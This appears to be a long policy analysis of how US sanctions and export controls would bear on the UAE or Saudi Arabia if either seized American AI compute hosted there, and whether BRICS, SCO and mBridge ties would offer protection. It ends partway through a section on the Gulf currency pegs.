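# BRICS, SCO and mBridge ties as Gulf protection against US sanctions over hosted AI compute

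## American compute in the Gulf and the ties that might protect a host

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are Gulf monarchies that sell oil for dollars and rely on the United States for much of their defence. Since 2025 both have set out to become major centres of artificial intelligence (AI). Their plans depend on American compute, meaning the specialised chips and servers, mostly from the US company Nvidia, used to train and run AI models. Both countries also maintain ties with groups and payment systems that do not include the United States. The best known are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) and a digital-currency project called mBridge.

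A takeover here means that one of these states, the host, takes control of the American compute on its soil against the will of the American owner or the US government. Washington could retaliate financially by cutting the host, its banks or its companies off from dollars, dollar payments or assets in the West. Would the host's ties to BRICS, the SCO and mBridge reduce the harm?

A takeover is hypothetical. No Gulf government has threatened one, and both countries accepted security conditions to get the chips. The possibility still matters because control over AI depends partly on where the data centres are. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the countries that host them will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Its financial model of data-centre investment ranks the UAE alongside the United States at the top, largely because big projects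 get built quickly there.

### Compute in the UAE

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and several US companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the compute for American hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon) and for cloud providers that they approve. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

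Very little of this was running in late 2026. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the data centre directory of the research group Epoch AI, still listed the campus's first phase at zero megawatts (MW) on 23 November. It projected 200 MW for December and the phase's full 1,000 MW for January 2028. Both dates are uncertain because the latest satellite image behind them is a year old and shows two half-finished buildings. If the projection holds, the campus will have computing power equivalent to about 253,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, at 200 MW and about two million at 1,000 MW.

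The other 4 GW are further off, and war has changed the plans for them. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that officials now expect to spread the later data centres across the country and perhaps put some of them underground. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran is the only state known to have knocked out American compute in the Gulf, and it belongs to BRICS, as does the UAE.

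American companies also run their own machines in the UAE. In November 2025 Microsoft reported having the equivalent of 21,500 older Nvidia A100 chips there, and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, so the installed and licensed chips together would provide about a tenth of the computing power of the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE.

Ownership differs between these sites. Microsoft's chips are in its own data centres. Epoch AI judges G42 to be the likely owner at Stargate UAE, with OpenAI as the user. The compute there is American-designed, exported on US terms and used mainly by an American company, but it probably belongs to G42, which a senior member of the ruling family controls.

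Export law is Washington's other source of leverage. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may buy advanced AI chips abroad. In July 2026 it greatly eased its controls on the UAE with a final rule that moved the country into Country Group A:5, a list of favoured destinations, and allowed certain recipients to take AI chips without a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The approved recipients are UAE government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies with their Emirati subsidiaries, which Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) lists as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Everyone else still needs a licence, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the exemption fails if any end user of the chips is not an approved recipient.

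G42's export licensing exemption is temporary. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), G42 and Core42 lose it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives 6 April, the date reached by counting the 270 days from the announcement instead of from publication. If the UAE diverted G42's chips today, an Emirati company would be breaking American export terms, but once G42 is a US company, the same act would start to look like the expropriation of an American firm.

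The loosening was at least partly a reward. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's praise for the UAE's "key role" in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. BIS also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI building with investment in American AI infrastructure. But in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States got in return. Either way, the UAE in late 2026 can buy most of what a takeover would give it, which is a good reason to think a takeover unlikely.

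### Compute in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is developing AI compute through Humain, an AI company under the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its plans are as large as the UAE's, at more than 6 GW according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Most of the figures, though, are for sites that Humain is still building, financing or putting out to tender. On the Red Sea coast, it has begun work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In Riyadh, it is seeking a contractor for another 100 MW, with an option to double that, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

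Humain signed two loans in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts one at up to $293 million for chips that would draw about 25 MW, and the other at up to $373 million for grid connections that could one day serve 1 GW, about forty times as much power.

Humain's planned 84 MW expansion with Nvidia includes 50 MW for a US customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the whole expansion involves about 27,000 chips, with the first deployments expected in the last quarter of 2026. Amazon also has a cloud project in Saudi Arabia, which was due to launch this year according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*.

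The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain is still under the earlier terms. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, Humain and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements that BIS would monitor. A Saudi takeover would therefore yield less compute than an Emirati one, and Washington could more easily cut off further supply.

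### Four forms of takeover

A government could take over compute in several ways, and some of them would leave it with no compute to use.

The crudest way for a host to take the compute is physical seizure, in which police or soldiers occupy the building and shut the American staff out. The host then has the chips, power and cooling, but the operator may hold the administrator passwords, manage the machines from abroad and keep the data encrypted, and it has strong reason to delete its AI models before leaving. Local engineers could probably wipe the servers and install open software, more easily in a building that G42 runs than in one of Microsoft's. Seizure would thus give the host working compute after a delay, but without the American models or any further American chips or support. A further deterrent at Stargate UAE is the presence of US troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, which The Straits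 Times reports is near the site.

The host could act more quietly by having a court or ministry order the company that runs the data centre to serve the host's own jobs, or to ignore an instruction from Washington. If the operator obeys, the host gets its best possible result, because the staff, software and machines carry on as before. An American operator, facing conflicting demands under US law, would probably not obey for long and might switch the service off. G42, an Emirati company, would find an Emirati order much harder to refuse. It has signed a binding agreement with Microsoft to meet US standards on physical security, export controls and customer checks, but under that contract Microsoft could claim for breach, not stop the Emirati state.

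Denial of service means that the host cuts off American users by blocking the network, the electricity or their accounts. This hurts OpenAI or Amazon immediately, but by itself it gives the host no usable compute, because the machines sit idle or locked. It counts as a takeover only in the sense that the host now controls access. A government might still like it as a threat, because it can restore access.

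The host could also transfer access to a third country, which in practice means letting Chinese companies use the chips. The compute would keep working, and American suppliers would go on supporting it if the arrangement stayed secret. The host would give up part of its capacity in exchange for money or favour. Existing controls are firmer on moving chips than on using them remotely. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains guidance of May 2026 under which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any subsidiary, wherever it is, of a company headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. That guidance covers shipments; against remote use, Washington relies more on the customer checks that the UAE promised in 2025 and on the conditions it attaches to sales. Transferring access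 is also the only form of takeover that needs a foreign partner, so a close tie to Beijing could be the motive for it as well as the hoped-for protection afterwards.

### The three ties

BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is a group of large emerging economies that holds yearly summits and has founded a development bank. The UAE joined in 2024. Saudi Arabia was invited in 2023 but has never formally answered.

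The SCO is a political and security organisation that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus have since joined. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are SCO partners, a status short of membership. The SCO decided in September 2025 to replace its older grades of observer and dialogue partner with this status.

mBridge is a shared ledger on which banks in China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the UAE and Saudi Arabia can settle payments in central bank digital currencies (CBDCs), which are central bank money in digital form. A payment over mBridge need not touch a dollar account at an American bank, and that is why people who worry about US sanctions, or hope to escape them, take an interest in it.

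### Hedging and insurance

Scholars of international relations usually call this behaviour hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers so that no single one can dictate terms. In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of Malaysia and Singapore, the Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik describes a state that responds to high stakes and high uncertainty by pursuing several policies at once, each meant to offset the risks of the others. Kuik's later work adds that a hedging state declines to take sides and wants a position to fall back on.

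An ally promises help in a stated event, a neutral state promises to help neither side, and a hedger promises as little as it can. The UAE plainly isn't neutral, since it hosts American troops and took part in the campaign against Iran, which counts in its favor in Washington. None of its ties to China or Russia obliges anyone to defend it. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper's *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) sets a stricter test for hedging than Kuik's. Under this test, a state hedges only when it leaves real doubt about its security alignment and makes a sacrifice to do so. Economic ties that require little sacrifice don't count, so a seat in BRICS may not be hedging.

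Kuik has aptly described hedging as a search for insurance, but the search can fail. Here, insurance means only a tie, formed in advance, that would reduce the host's loss if the United States retaliated. Anyone who claims that a tie is insurance in this sense should be able to answer four questions.

1. What event triggers it? A fire policy names fire, and NATO's treaty names armed attack. Where no text names US sanctions as the event, the host has only its partner's goodwill on the day.
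2. Who pays? A summit declaration has no bank account. Some treasury, central bank or commercial bank has to release the money, and it may have dollar business of its own to protect.
3. How much, and how fast? A development loan that takes a year to approve is no use to a country that must pay for food imports next month.
4. What does it cost to hold? Part of the price falls due before any crisis. According to the Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips, so a tie to Beijing strong enough to be worth having in a crisis might cost the host the compute itself.

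Experts disagree about how much the Gulf's ties would protect it from US sanctions. The economist Agathe Demarais, who wrote a book on how US sanctions backfire, argued in *The End of the Age of Sanctions?* (2022) that currency swaps between central banks, payment networks outside the West and digital currencies were together helping governments shield themselves. On this view, each new channel reduces Washington's leverage a little, even if none replaces the dollar. Jim O'Neill, the former Goldman Sachs economist who coined the acronym BRIC in 2001, argues in *The BRICS Still Don't Matter* (2024) that the group is mainly symbolic and that its members agree on too little to do anything of substance together.

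Demarais, however, discusses ways of moving money, while O'Neill discusses a group of governments. A host abandoned by the group might still have a working payment channel, or it might receive the group's public support while every bank in the member countries refused its business.

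## How US financial retaliation would work

A foreign bank holds most of its dollars as a balance at an American bank, which gives Washington much of its financial power over a Gulf host.

### One payment from Dubai to Seoul

Suppose a Dubai importer owes a South Korean manufacturer $2 million for cooling equipment. The importer's Emirati bank keeps a dollar account at Citibank in New York, and the manufacturer's bank in Seoul keeps one at JPMorgan Chase. An account that one bank holds at another is a correspondent account. The payment takes five steps, much like those in a worked example from the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago:

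1. The importer instructs its bank, which takes $2 million off the importer's balance. So far everything has happened in Dubai.
2. The Emirati bank sends Citibank a payment instruction over SWIFT, the messaging network that links more than 11,000 financial institutions.
3. Citibank checks the names against US sanctions lists and takes $2 million off the Emirati bank's account.
4. Citibank pays JPMorgan through one of two American settlement systems, CHIPS or Fedwire.
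5. JPMorgan makes its own checks, adds $2 million to the Korean bank's account and notifies that bank over SWIFT. The Korean bank credits the manufacturer.

No dollars have left the United States. Two American banks have changed what they owe to two foreign ones.

SWIFT carries only messages, not money, as an official quoted by the Atlanta Fed (2022) points out. The money moves in step 4. Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, moves balances between banks' accounts at the central bank one payment at a time, and each transfer is final at once. Only domestic institutions can use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Financial Messaging Systems*. CHIPS, a private system owned by large banks, offsets payments against one another through the day, so Citibank and JPMorgan need far less cash to settle what they owe. If both foreign banks used Citibank, step 4 would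 be unnecessary, because Citibank would adjust two accounts on its own books.

Washington has the least direct authority over step 2. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative under EU law, and it removed Iranian banks in 2012 after the EU sanctioned them. But in 2018 it suspended Iranian banks again when only the United States had reimposed sanctions, so American pressure can be enough. A bank cut off from SWIFT could still send its instructions some other way, if Citibank were free to act on them.

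US power is greatest at step 3. If the importer is on the US blocking list, Citibank must freeze the $2 million and cannot return it. If the Emirati bank has lost its correspondent account, the payment can't start because there is no balance to draw on. JPMorgan can stop the money in step 5 for the same reasons if the supplier or its bank is the target. The Federal Reserve and CHIPS seldom need to intervene, because Citibank and JPMorgan already obey US law. The Korean bank is the only one that US law doesn't directly reach, but Washington can threaten it in another way.

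### The emergency powers law

Most of this authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) places it at the centre of the modern US sanctions system. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and may then block or prohibit almost any transaction in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Neither Congress nor a court has to approve beforehand, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

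A foreign government's seizure of American AI compute would probably meet IEEPA's emergency requirement easily. Presidents have declared dozens of IEEPA emergencies that are still in force, including the first, over the Iranian hostage crisis. The firmer limit is that the law lets the president block foreigners' property only when it is subject to US jurisdiction, as a federal court restated in *Vassiliades v. Blinken*. The president could therefore block an Emirati deposit in New York but not an Emirati gold bar in Abu Dhabi.

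A target whose money is blocked still owns it but can't use it. IEEPA lets the president confiscate the money only if the United States is at war or under attack. Congress therefore had to pass a separate law in 2024 before a president could confiscate Russian state assets.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and so struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. The ruling would do little to protect a Gulf host from sanctions, because the opinion gives blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows. It also stresses that presidents have regularly used the law for purposes other than tariffs.

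A lawyer for the host might still use the Supreme Court's tariff ruling to challenge a freeze. Chief Justice Roberts also argued that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of great economic importance, even in an emergency, and freezing hundreds of billions of dollars would certainly qualify. But only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, and IEEPA explicitly authorizes blocking. The ruling therefore leaves a gap in the middle of the range of penalties, because the president can use IEEPA to forbid all dealings with an Emirati bank but not to put a 10% duty on Emirati aluminium.

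### The tools, from narrowest to broadest

Within the Treasury, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most sanctions, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) handles money-laundering measures. Five tools matter for a Gulf host.

| Tool | Legal basis | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one company | An executive order under IEEPA | The president sets the grounds; OFAC picks the company | Same day |
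| Restricting a bank's correspondent accounts | An order under IEEPA, or a sanctions statute | The Treasury | Same day for new accounts; often about a month for existing ones |
| Section 311 | USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 | FinCEN, after consulting other agencies | Months in law, days in effect |
| Blocking a central bank's assets | An executive order under IEEPA | The president | Hours |
| Secondary sanctions | Orders under IEEPA, or statutes that name the forbidden business | The president or Congress makes the threat; the Treasury carries it out | The threat deters at once |

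The obvious first target for a block would be the company that took control of the chips, which at Stargate UAE would be G42. The order would freeze its property within US reach and bar Americans from dealing with it. OFAC also treats as blocked any company in which blocked owners together own half or more, so the order would cover G42's majority-owned subsidiaries without naming them. The ban applies even to a listed person's home. After OFAC listed Francesca Albanese, a United Nations investigator, in July 2025, it issued a licence for the upkeep and sale of her family's flat in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

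Large companies are harder to block than individuals, because their customers suffer too. On 6 April 2018 OFAC listed Rusal, the Russian aluminium producer, along with its main owner, Oleg Deripaska. Rusal's Hong Kong shares lost half their value on the next trading day. Aluminium prices jumped, European manufacturers protested, and OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for winding down business with the company. It lifted the sanctions on Rusal in January 2019, after Deripaska had reduced his stake. Blocking G42 would similarly affect American firms. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and OpenAI is the intended user of its largest data centre, so both would need licences from the first day. OFAC could issue them quickly, but every exception would also give G42 some relief.

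Restricting a bank's correspondent accounts does wider damage, since it affects every customer who needs dollars. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Treasury ordered American banks to close their accounts for Sberbank within 30 days. Sberbank held about a third of Russian bank assets. OFAC did not freeze its property until April. For a Gulf host, the equivalent would be an order against a big Emirati or Saudi bank, which would also hurt importers with no connection to AI.

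*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, the working paper behind the Becker Friedman Institute's example, tracks correspondent relationships from 2021 to 2025. Among banks that reported any correspondents, 87% had one for dollars before being sanctioned and 28% afterwards. For euros, the share fell from 85% to 22%. Banks that kept some access to dollars typically needed about a third more links to reach banks in their main trading partners. Sanctions usually leave a bank with some route, but these longer chains are slower and riskier because each bank has to trust the next without the Federal Reserve to settle between them.

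#### Section 311 and the Emirati cases of 2026

Section 311 lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank, a class of transactions or a country to be "of primary money laundering concern". It can then bar American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the target. FinCEN, which exercises this power, must consult the State and Justice Departments before making the finding. It must also consult the Federal Reserve before prohibiting the accounts.

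Washington has twice targeted banks in the UAE with this power since August 2026, as part of a pressure campaign against Iran. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) concerns the five Emirati branches of an Egyptian state bank. FinCEN identified 103 suspected Iranian front companies that had moved about $1.8 billion through accounts there since January 2024. The branches have about $6 billion in assets and three correspondent banks in the United States. The rule would close their accounts at those banks and require American banks to warn other foreign banks that they could lose their own accounts if they let Banque Misr UAE use them. Banque Misr UAE could still do business in other currencies if no American institution took part.

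In the second case, on 2 December, FinCEN proposed the same treatment for the Emirati branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited over $775 million in suspect transactions, and OFAC sanctioned one of the bank's employees. The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan's UBL* reports that the sanctions on the employee took effect immediately, while the rule against the branches must first go through 30 days of public comment.

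A proposed rule may cause a bank to fail before the rule becomes final. On 13 February 2018, FinCEN proposed a Section 311 rule against ABLV, then Latvia's third-largest bank. Customers withdrew about €600 million, the bank could not get dollars, and eleven days after the proposal the European Central Bank declared that it was failing or likely to fail.

The Emirati authorities seem to understand this. Two days after FinCEN announced the Banque Misr proposal, The National's *UAE Central Bank orders urgent probe into Banque Misr branches* (2026) reported that the regulator was already investigating. It has since found anti-money-laundering violations at United Bank too, according to Varghese's *UAE Central Bank finds anti-money laundering violations at United Bank, weighs action*. These were branches of foreign banks, which the UAE had little reason to defend. A case against a national champion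 would be a much harder test of its willingness to comply.

Section 311 covers money laundering, not data centre takeovers, but to use it the Treasury would need only a plausible laundering case against an Emirati bank. Its files on Iranian money in Dubai might well provide one. The law imposes a stronger restraint by requiring FinCEN to consider harm to the international payment system and to legitimate business. FinCEN expected minimal disruption from cutting off Banque Misr's five branches, but it could hardly claim the same for the UAE's largest bank, let alone the whole country.

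#### Freezing a central bank: 1979 and 2022

The most drastic direct measure is to freeze the host's own reserves. President Carter did this to Iran in 1979, in the first use of IEEPA. Militants had taken American hostages in Tehran on 4 November. On the morning of 14 November, hours after news that Iran planned to withdraw its deposits from American banks, Carter blocked all Iranian government property within US reach, about $12 billion. Nearly half of it was in American banks' branches abroad, mostly in London, and Washington claimed authority over that money too.

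Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran released the American hostages and the United States released most of the Iranian money it had frozen, but less than $3 billion of it went to Iran in cash straight away. Much of the rest repaid loans from American and other banks. Another $1 billion went into an account to compensate Americans with claims against Iran, including companies whose property was taken in the revolution. A tribunal in The Hague decided what each should get. If a Gulf host seized American chips, the United States could likewise use the host's frozen reserves to compensate the owner.

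The Russian case was far larger and depended on more governments. On 26 February 2022 the United States, the EU and other allies announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves. The US Treasury issued its order two days later, before American markets opened. Together, these governments immobilised about $300 billion, close to half of Russia's reserves. On the day of the Treasury's order, the rouble fell by as much as almost 30%, and the central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20%.

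Only about $5 billion of Russia's $300 billion in frozen reserves was in the United States. Most of the rest was in Europe, mainly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. An American order alone would have frozen little of the money. European governments acted because Russia had invaded a neighbour, and they might not do the same over a data centre in Abu Dhabi. But Washington would need less help from its allies against the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which peg their currencies to the dollar and need large dollar holdings to do it, whereas Russia had spent years moving its reserves out of dollars.

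#### Reaching banks that US law does not cover

Washington can threaten banks like the Korean one in step 5 with secondary sanctions, even if they have done nothing on American soil. A bank that does business with the target may lose its own American accounts or be put on the blocking list. It then has to choose between the target's business and access to dollars, and most banks readily choose dollars.

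Congress threatened Iran's oil trade through a defence law that President Obama signed on 31 December 2011. Foreign banks that handled oil payments for Iran's central bank risked losing their US correspondent accounts, unless their governments had significantly reduced purchases of Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to roughly half that by 2013, though an EU embargo accounted for part of the fall. The Treasury also showed that it would punish a Chinese bank when it cut off Bank of Kunlun in July 2012 for moving hundreds of millions of dollars for Iranian banks.

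Banks are also cautious because ordinary US law already covers any payment that passes through New York, and few compliance departments will risk a large penalty for one customer. BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for processing such payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

Emirati banks already face such threats over their Iranian customers. When the Treasury announced its action against United Bank, it warned that it would cut off anyone who helped Iran launder money or evade sanctions, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Moves to Cut UAE Branches of Pakistan-Based Bank* (2026). After a takeover, the Treasury could give banks in Seoul, Singapore and Mumbai the same warning about their Emirati customers.

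### What US law says about seized American property

US law also has rules written specifically for governments that take American property abroad. They are weaker than their reputation.

The best-known US law against expropriation is the Hickenlooper Amendment of 1962. It requires the president to suspend foreign aid to a country that seizes ownership or control of American property and fails to take appropriate steps towards full compensation within six months. The United States used it against Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1963, after a dispute over the property of American oil companies. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are so rich that losing American aid would hardly matter to them.

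The Hickenlooper Amendment might not apply to Stargate UAE. It protects property that belongs to US citizens, or to companies in which US citizens hold at least half of the beneficial ownership. If Emiratis still own most of G42 after it becomes a US company, the amendment would not cover it. Microsoft's own chips in the UAE are much more clearly covered.

In a second amendment, from 1964, Congress told American courts not to use the act of state doctrine to dismiss claims to property taken in breach of international law. Under that doctrine, judges normally refuse to rule on the validity of what a foreign government does on its own territory. Courts have mostly confined the amendment to cases where the property or its proceeds reach the United States. On that reading, the amendment would not cover chips that stay in Abu Dhabi.

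The owner would also have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally do not try another country. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes an exception for property taken in violation of international law, if there is a commercial link to the United States. The Supreme Court has narrowed this exception twice. In *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021), it held that the exception does not cover property a state takes from its own nationals. In *Republic of Hungary v. Simon* (2025), it held that a government does not create the commercial link merely by mixing proceeds from the taken property with its general funds and later spending some of those funds in the United States.

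Under *Philipp*, American courts would treat an Emirati seizure of G42's servers as a domestic matter as long as G42 is an Emirati company. Reincorporating in the United States could change that, though the Hickenlooper Amendment might still not apply. Microsoft could face a similar problem if it holds its chips through a local subsidiary, and would then probably have to sue for its own loss as the shareholder. A contract with an arbitration clause might serve Microsoft better than any of these statutes.

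A private American owner who won a lawsuit against a Gulf government could still struggle to collect, because the 1976 act also protects a foreign central bank's own reserves from creditors with court judgments. That protection applies to lawsuits and did not stop Carter in 1979 or Biden in 2022 from freezing central bank reserves. The president can therefore immobilise a Gulf government's money within hours, while a private owner's claim is slow and uncertain.

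International law allows a state to expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate and pays compensation. A wealthy host could therefore take the chips and offer their full price the same day, an option Russia and Iran did not really have. Payment would weaken the owner's lawsuit and remove the basis for applying the Hickenlooper Amendment. It would not stop an IEEPA order, because the emergency would be the loss of control over the compute, whatever the host had paid.

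### Weaponized interdependence and the cost of overuse

This kind of power is usually called "weaponized interdependence," after Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that new users of global networks prefer to connect where others are already connected, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub and agencies able to exploit it can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

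The United States has used both effects before. Lawfare recounts that it used SWIFT data to find out who was funding terrorist groups after the attacks of September 2001, and that in 2012 it worked with Europe to make SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. The Banque Misr case combines the two effects. FinCEN could count the front companies using five branches in the Emirates partly because it had non-public financial data, and it then moved to close the accounts. A host planning a takeover would have to assume that Washington could see it moving its dollars beforehand.

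The Chicago figures support the claim about hubs. The top ten banks in the dollar network account for 77% of its connectedness by the researchers' measure, compared with 52% for the top ten in the yuan network. Of the banks in emerging and developing economies that list their correspondents, 90% have a dollar correspondent and 34% have a yuan correspondent.

Critics object that heavy use of this power drives its targets to alternatives. The political scientist Daniel McDowell makes the fullest case in *Bucking the Buck* (2023). He argues that sanctions add political risk to the dollar, and that governments that fear being next respond by holding fewer dollars and trying to trade in other currencies. The response is clearest in reserves, where a government can act alone by buying gold, and slower in trade, where the other side has to accept the new currency.

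Russia is the standard example. Its reported holdings of US government bonds fell from $96 billion to $15 billion between March and May 2018, as the Rusal sanctions hit. The move gave it only partial protection four years later. Russia had put much of its money into euros, which offered little protection because Europe froze them, but the gold and yuan that made up more than a third of its reserves stayed out of Western hands.

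Sanctions have also pushed payments towards the yuan, mainly in heavily sanctioned countries, as McDowell's argument predicts. In 2021 the yuan almost never offered the shortest payment route from a bank in Belarus to a bank abroad. By 2025 it did so for about 20% of foreign institutions, a larger share than the dollar alone. Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia saw similar changes. Elsewhere, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point, and the shares of the dollar and the euro hardly changed.

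For now this evidence favours Farrell and Newman. The backlash is concentrated in countries that had already lost much of their access to dollars and had few other choices. McDowell may still prove right over a decade or two, particularly if Washington uses these tools against a rich partner that has so far done most of what it asked. Even then, a host that seized compute in 2027 would have to pay its bills through the network in place that year.

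If Washington sanctioned only one of the host's banks, the others might still lose foreign correspondents. In the four heavily sanctioned countries, unsanctioned banks also lost dollar, euro and pound connections, probably because their correspondents feared that they would be next. These banks turned to the yuan to compensate, but the sanctioned banks lost some of their yuan correspondents as well.

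## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia have at risk in dollars

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are far richer than most targets of US sanctions, but they keep much of their wealth in dollars and promise to exchange their currencies for dollars at a fixed rate. A freeze on their dollar assets would deprive them of that wealth and undermine their currencies.

### What they own and what they owe

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Kind of figure |
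|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank foreign assets | $298 billion (February 2026) | About $450 billion (mid-2025) | Published |
| US Treasury securities | Roughly $100 billion (2025) | Roughly $130 billion (2025) | Published by the US Treasury, but incomplete |
| State investment funds | More than $2 trillion | About $913 billion in the main fund (end of 2024) | Official statements |
| Part of the funds in the United States | Perhaps $450 billion to $600 billion in the largest fund | Probably well under $155 billion in the main fund | Estimate |
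| Oil sold for dollars | Most | Most | Estimate |

The Emirati reserve figure comes from the Central Bank of the UAE's *Central Bank Foreign Assets (Monthly)*, which lists 1,095.6 billion dirhams for the end of February 2026, when the war with Iran began. That figure excludes the country's holdings at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which may explain why the UAE's ambassador in Washington spoke of more than $300 billion, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *UAE ambassador rejects external funding claims, cites Dh7.34 trillion in assets* (2026). The ambassador also gave the $2 trillion figure for the state funds.

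Neither central bank publishes how much of its reserves is in dollars or in which countries they are held. Their currencies' dollar pegs make a high dollar share likely, but any exact percentage is a guess. The US Treasury's data on who owns its bonds can't provide one, because they are based largely on the custodian's location. A Treasury bond that the UAE holds through Belgium may be counted as Belgian. Gold is the clearest non-dollar holding. The UAE's central bank had 40.82 billion dirhams of it (about $11 billion) at the end of April, according to Reddy (2026), in *CBUAE gold bullion reserves rise 41.8% YoY to Dh40.82 billion at end-April*.

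The sovereign funds are harder to measure. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the UAE's largest, does not publish its total assets, which outside trackers put at about $1 trillion. The table's estimate multiplies that figure by the fund's published target range for North America, 45% to 60%. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is almost as large but keeps about four-fifths of its money at home. Saudi Arabia therefore has more to lose than the UAE if Washington freezes only central bank assets, but the UAE has more to lose if the freeze also covers sovereign funds. To reach those funds, Washington would have to name them in its sanctions or block the whole government.

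Oil brings in most of the new dollars. The Gulf states have largely sold it in dollars, according to Treasury & Risk (2026), though neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia publishes a breakdown.

Emirati banks also owe dollars. At the end of August 2025, their customers held about $95 billion worth of foreign-currency demand and savings deposits, based on figures in Gulf Today (2026). Most of that is probably in dollars, and fixed-term deposits would add to it. Non-residents, who tend to withdraw their money first in a crisis, hold about a tenth of all Emirati bank deposits, judging by the February totals in Hit 96.7's *UAE economy continues ascent with robust growth in early 2026*. The central bank can print only dirhams, so it cannot create dollars to rescue a bank that owes them.

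### How the pegs work

The UAE has pegged its currency at 3.6725 dirhams to the dollar since 1997, and Saudi Arabia has pegged its own at 3.75 riyals since 1986. If savers in Dubai became nervous, they might move their savings into dollars.

1. She asks her bank to convert 367,250 dirhams. The bank takes them off her account and gives her $100,000.
2. Many other customers do the same, and the bank runs short of dollars. It buys more from the central bank at the fixed rate.
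3. The central bank takes dirhams off the bank's account with it, and pays dollars into the bank's correspondent account in New York.
4. The dirhams that the central bank has taken back no longer circulate. Banks have fewer of them to lend to one another, so interest rates rise. Higher rates make dirhams more attractive and slow the selling.

Few people test whether the central bank will complete step 3, because they trust it to. To keep that trust, the Gulf states give up an independent interest rate. When the Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time since 2023, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain raised theirs by the same quarter of a point that day, as TradeArabia's *Gulf central banks raise rates after Fed hike* (2026) reports.

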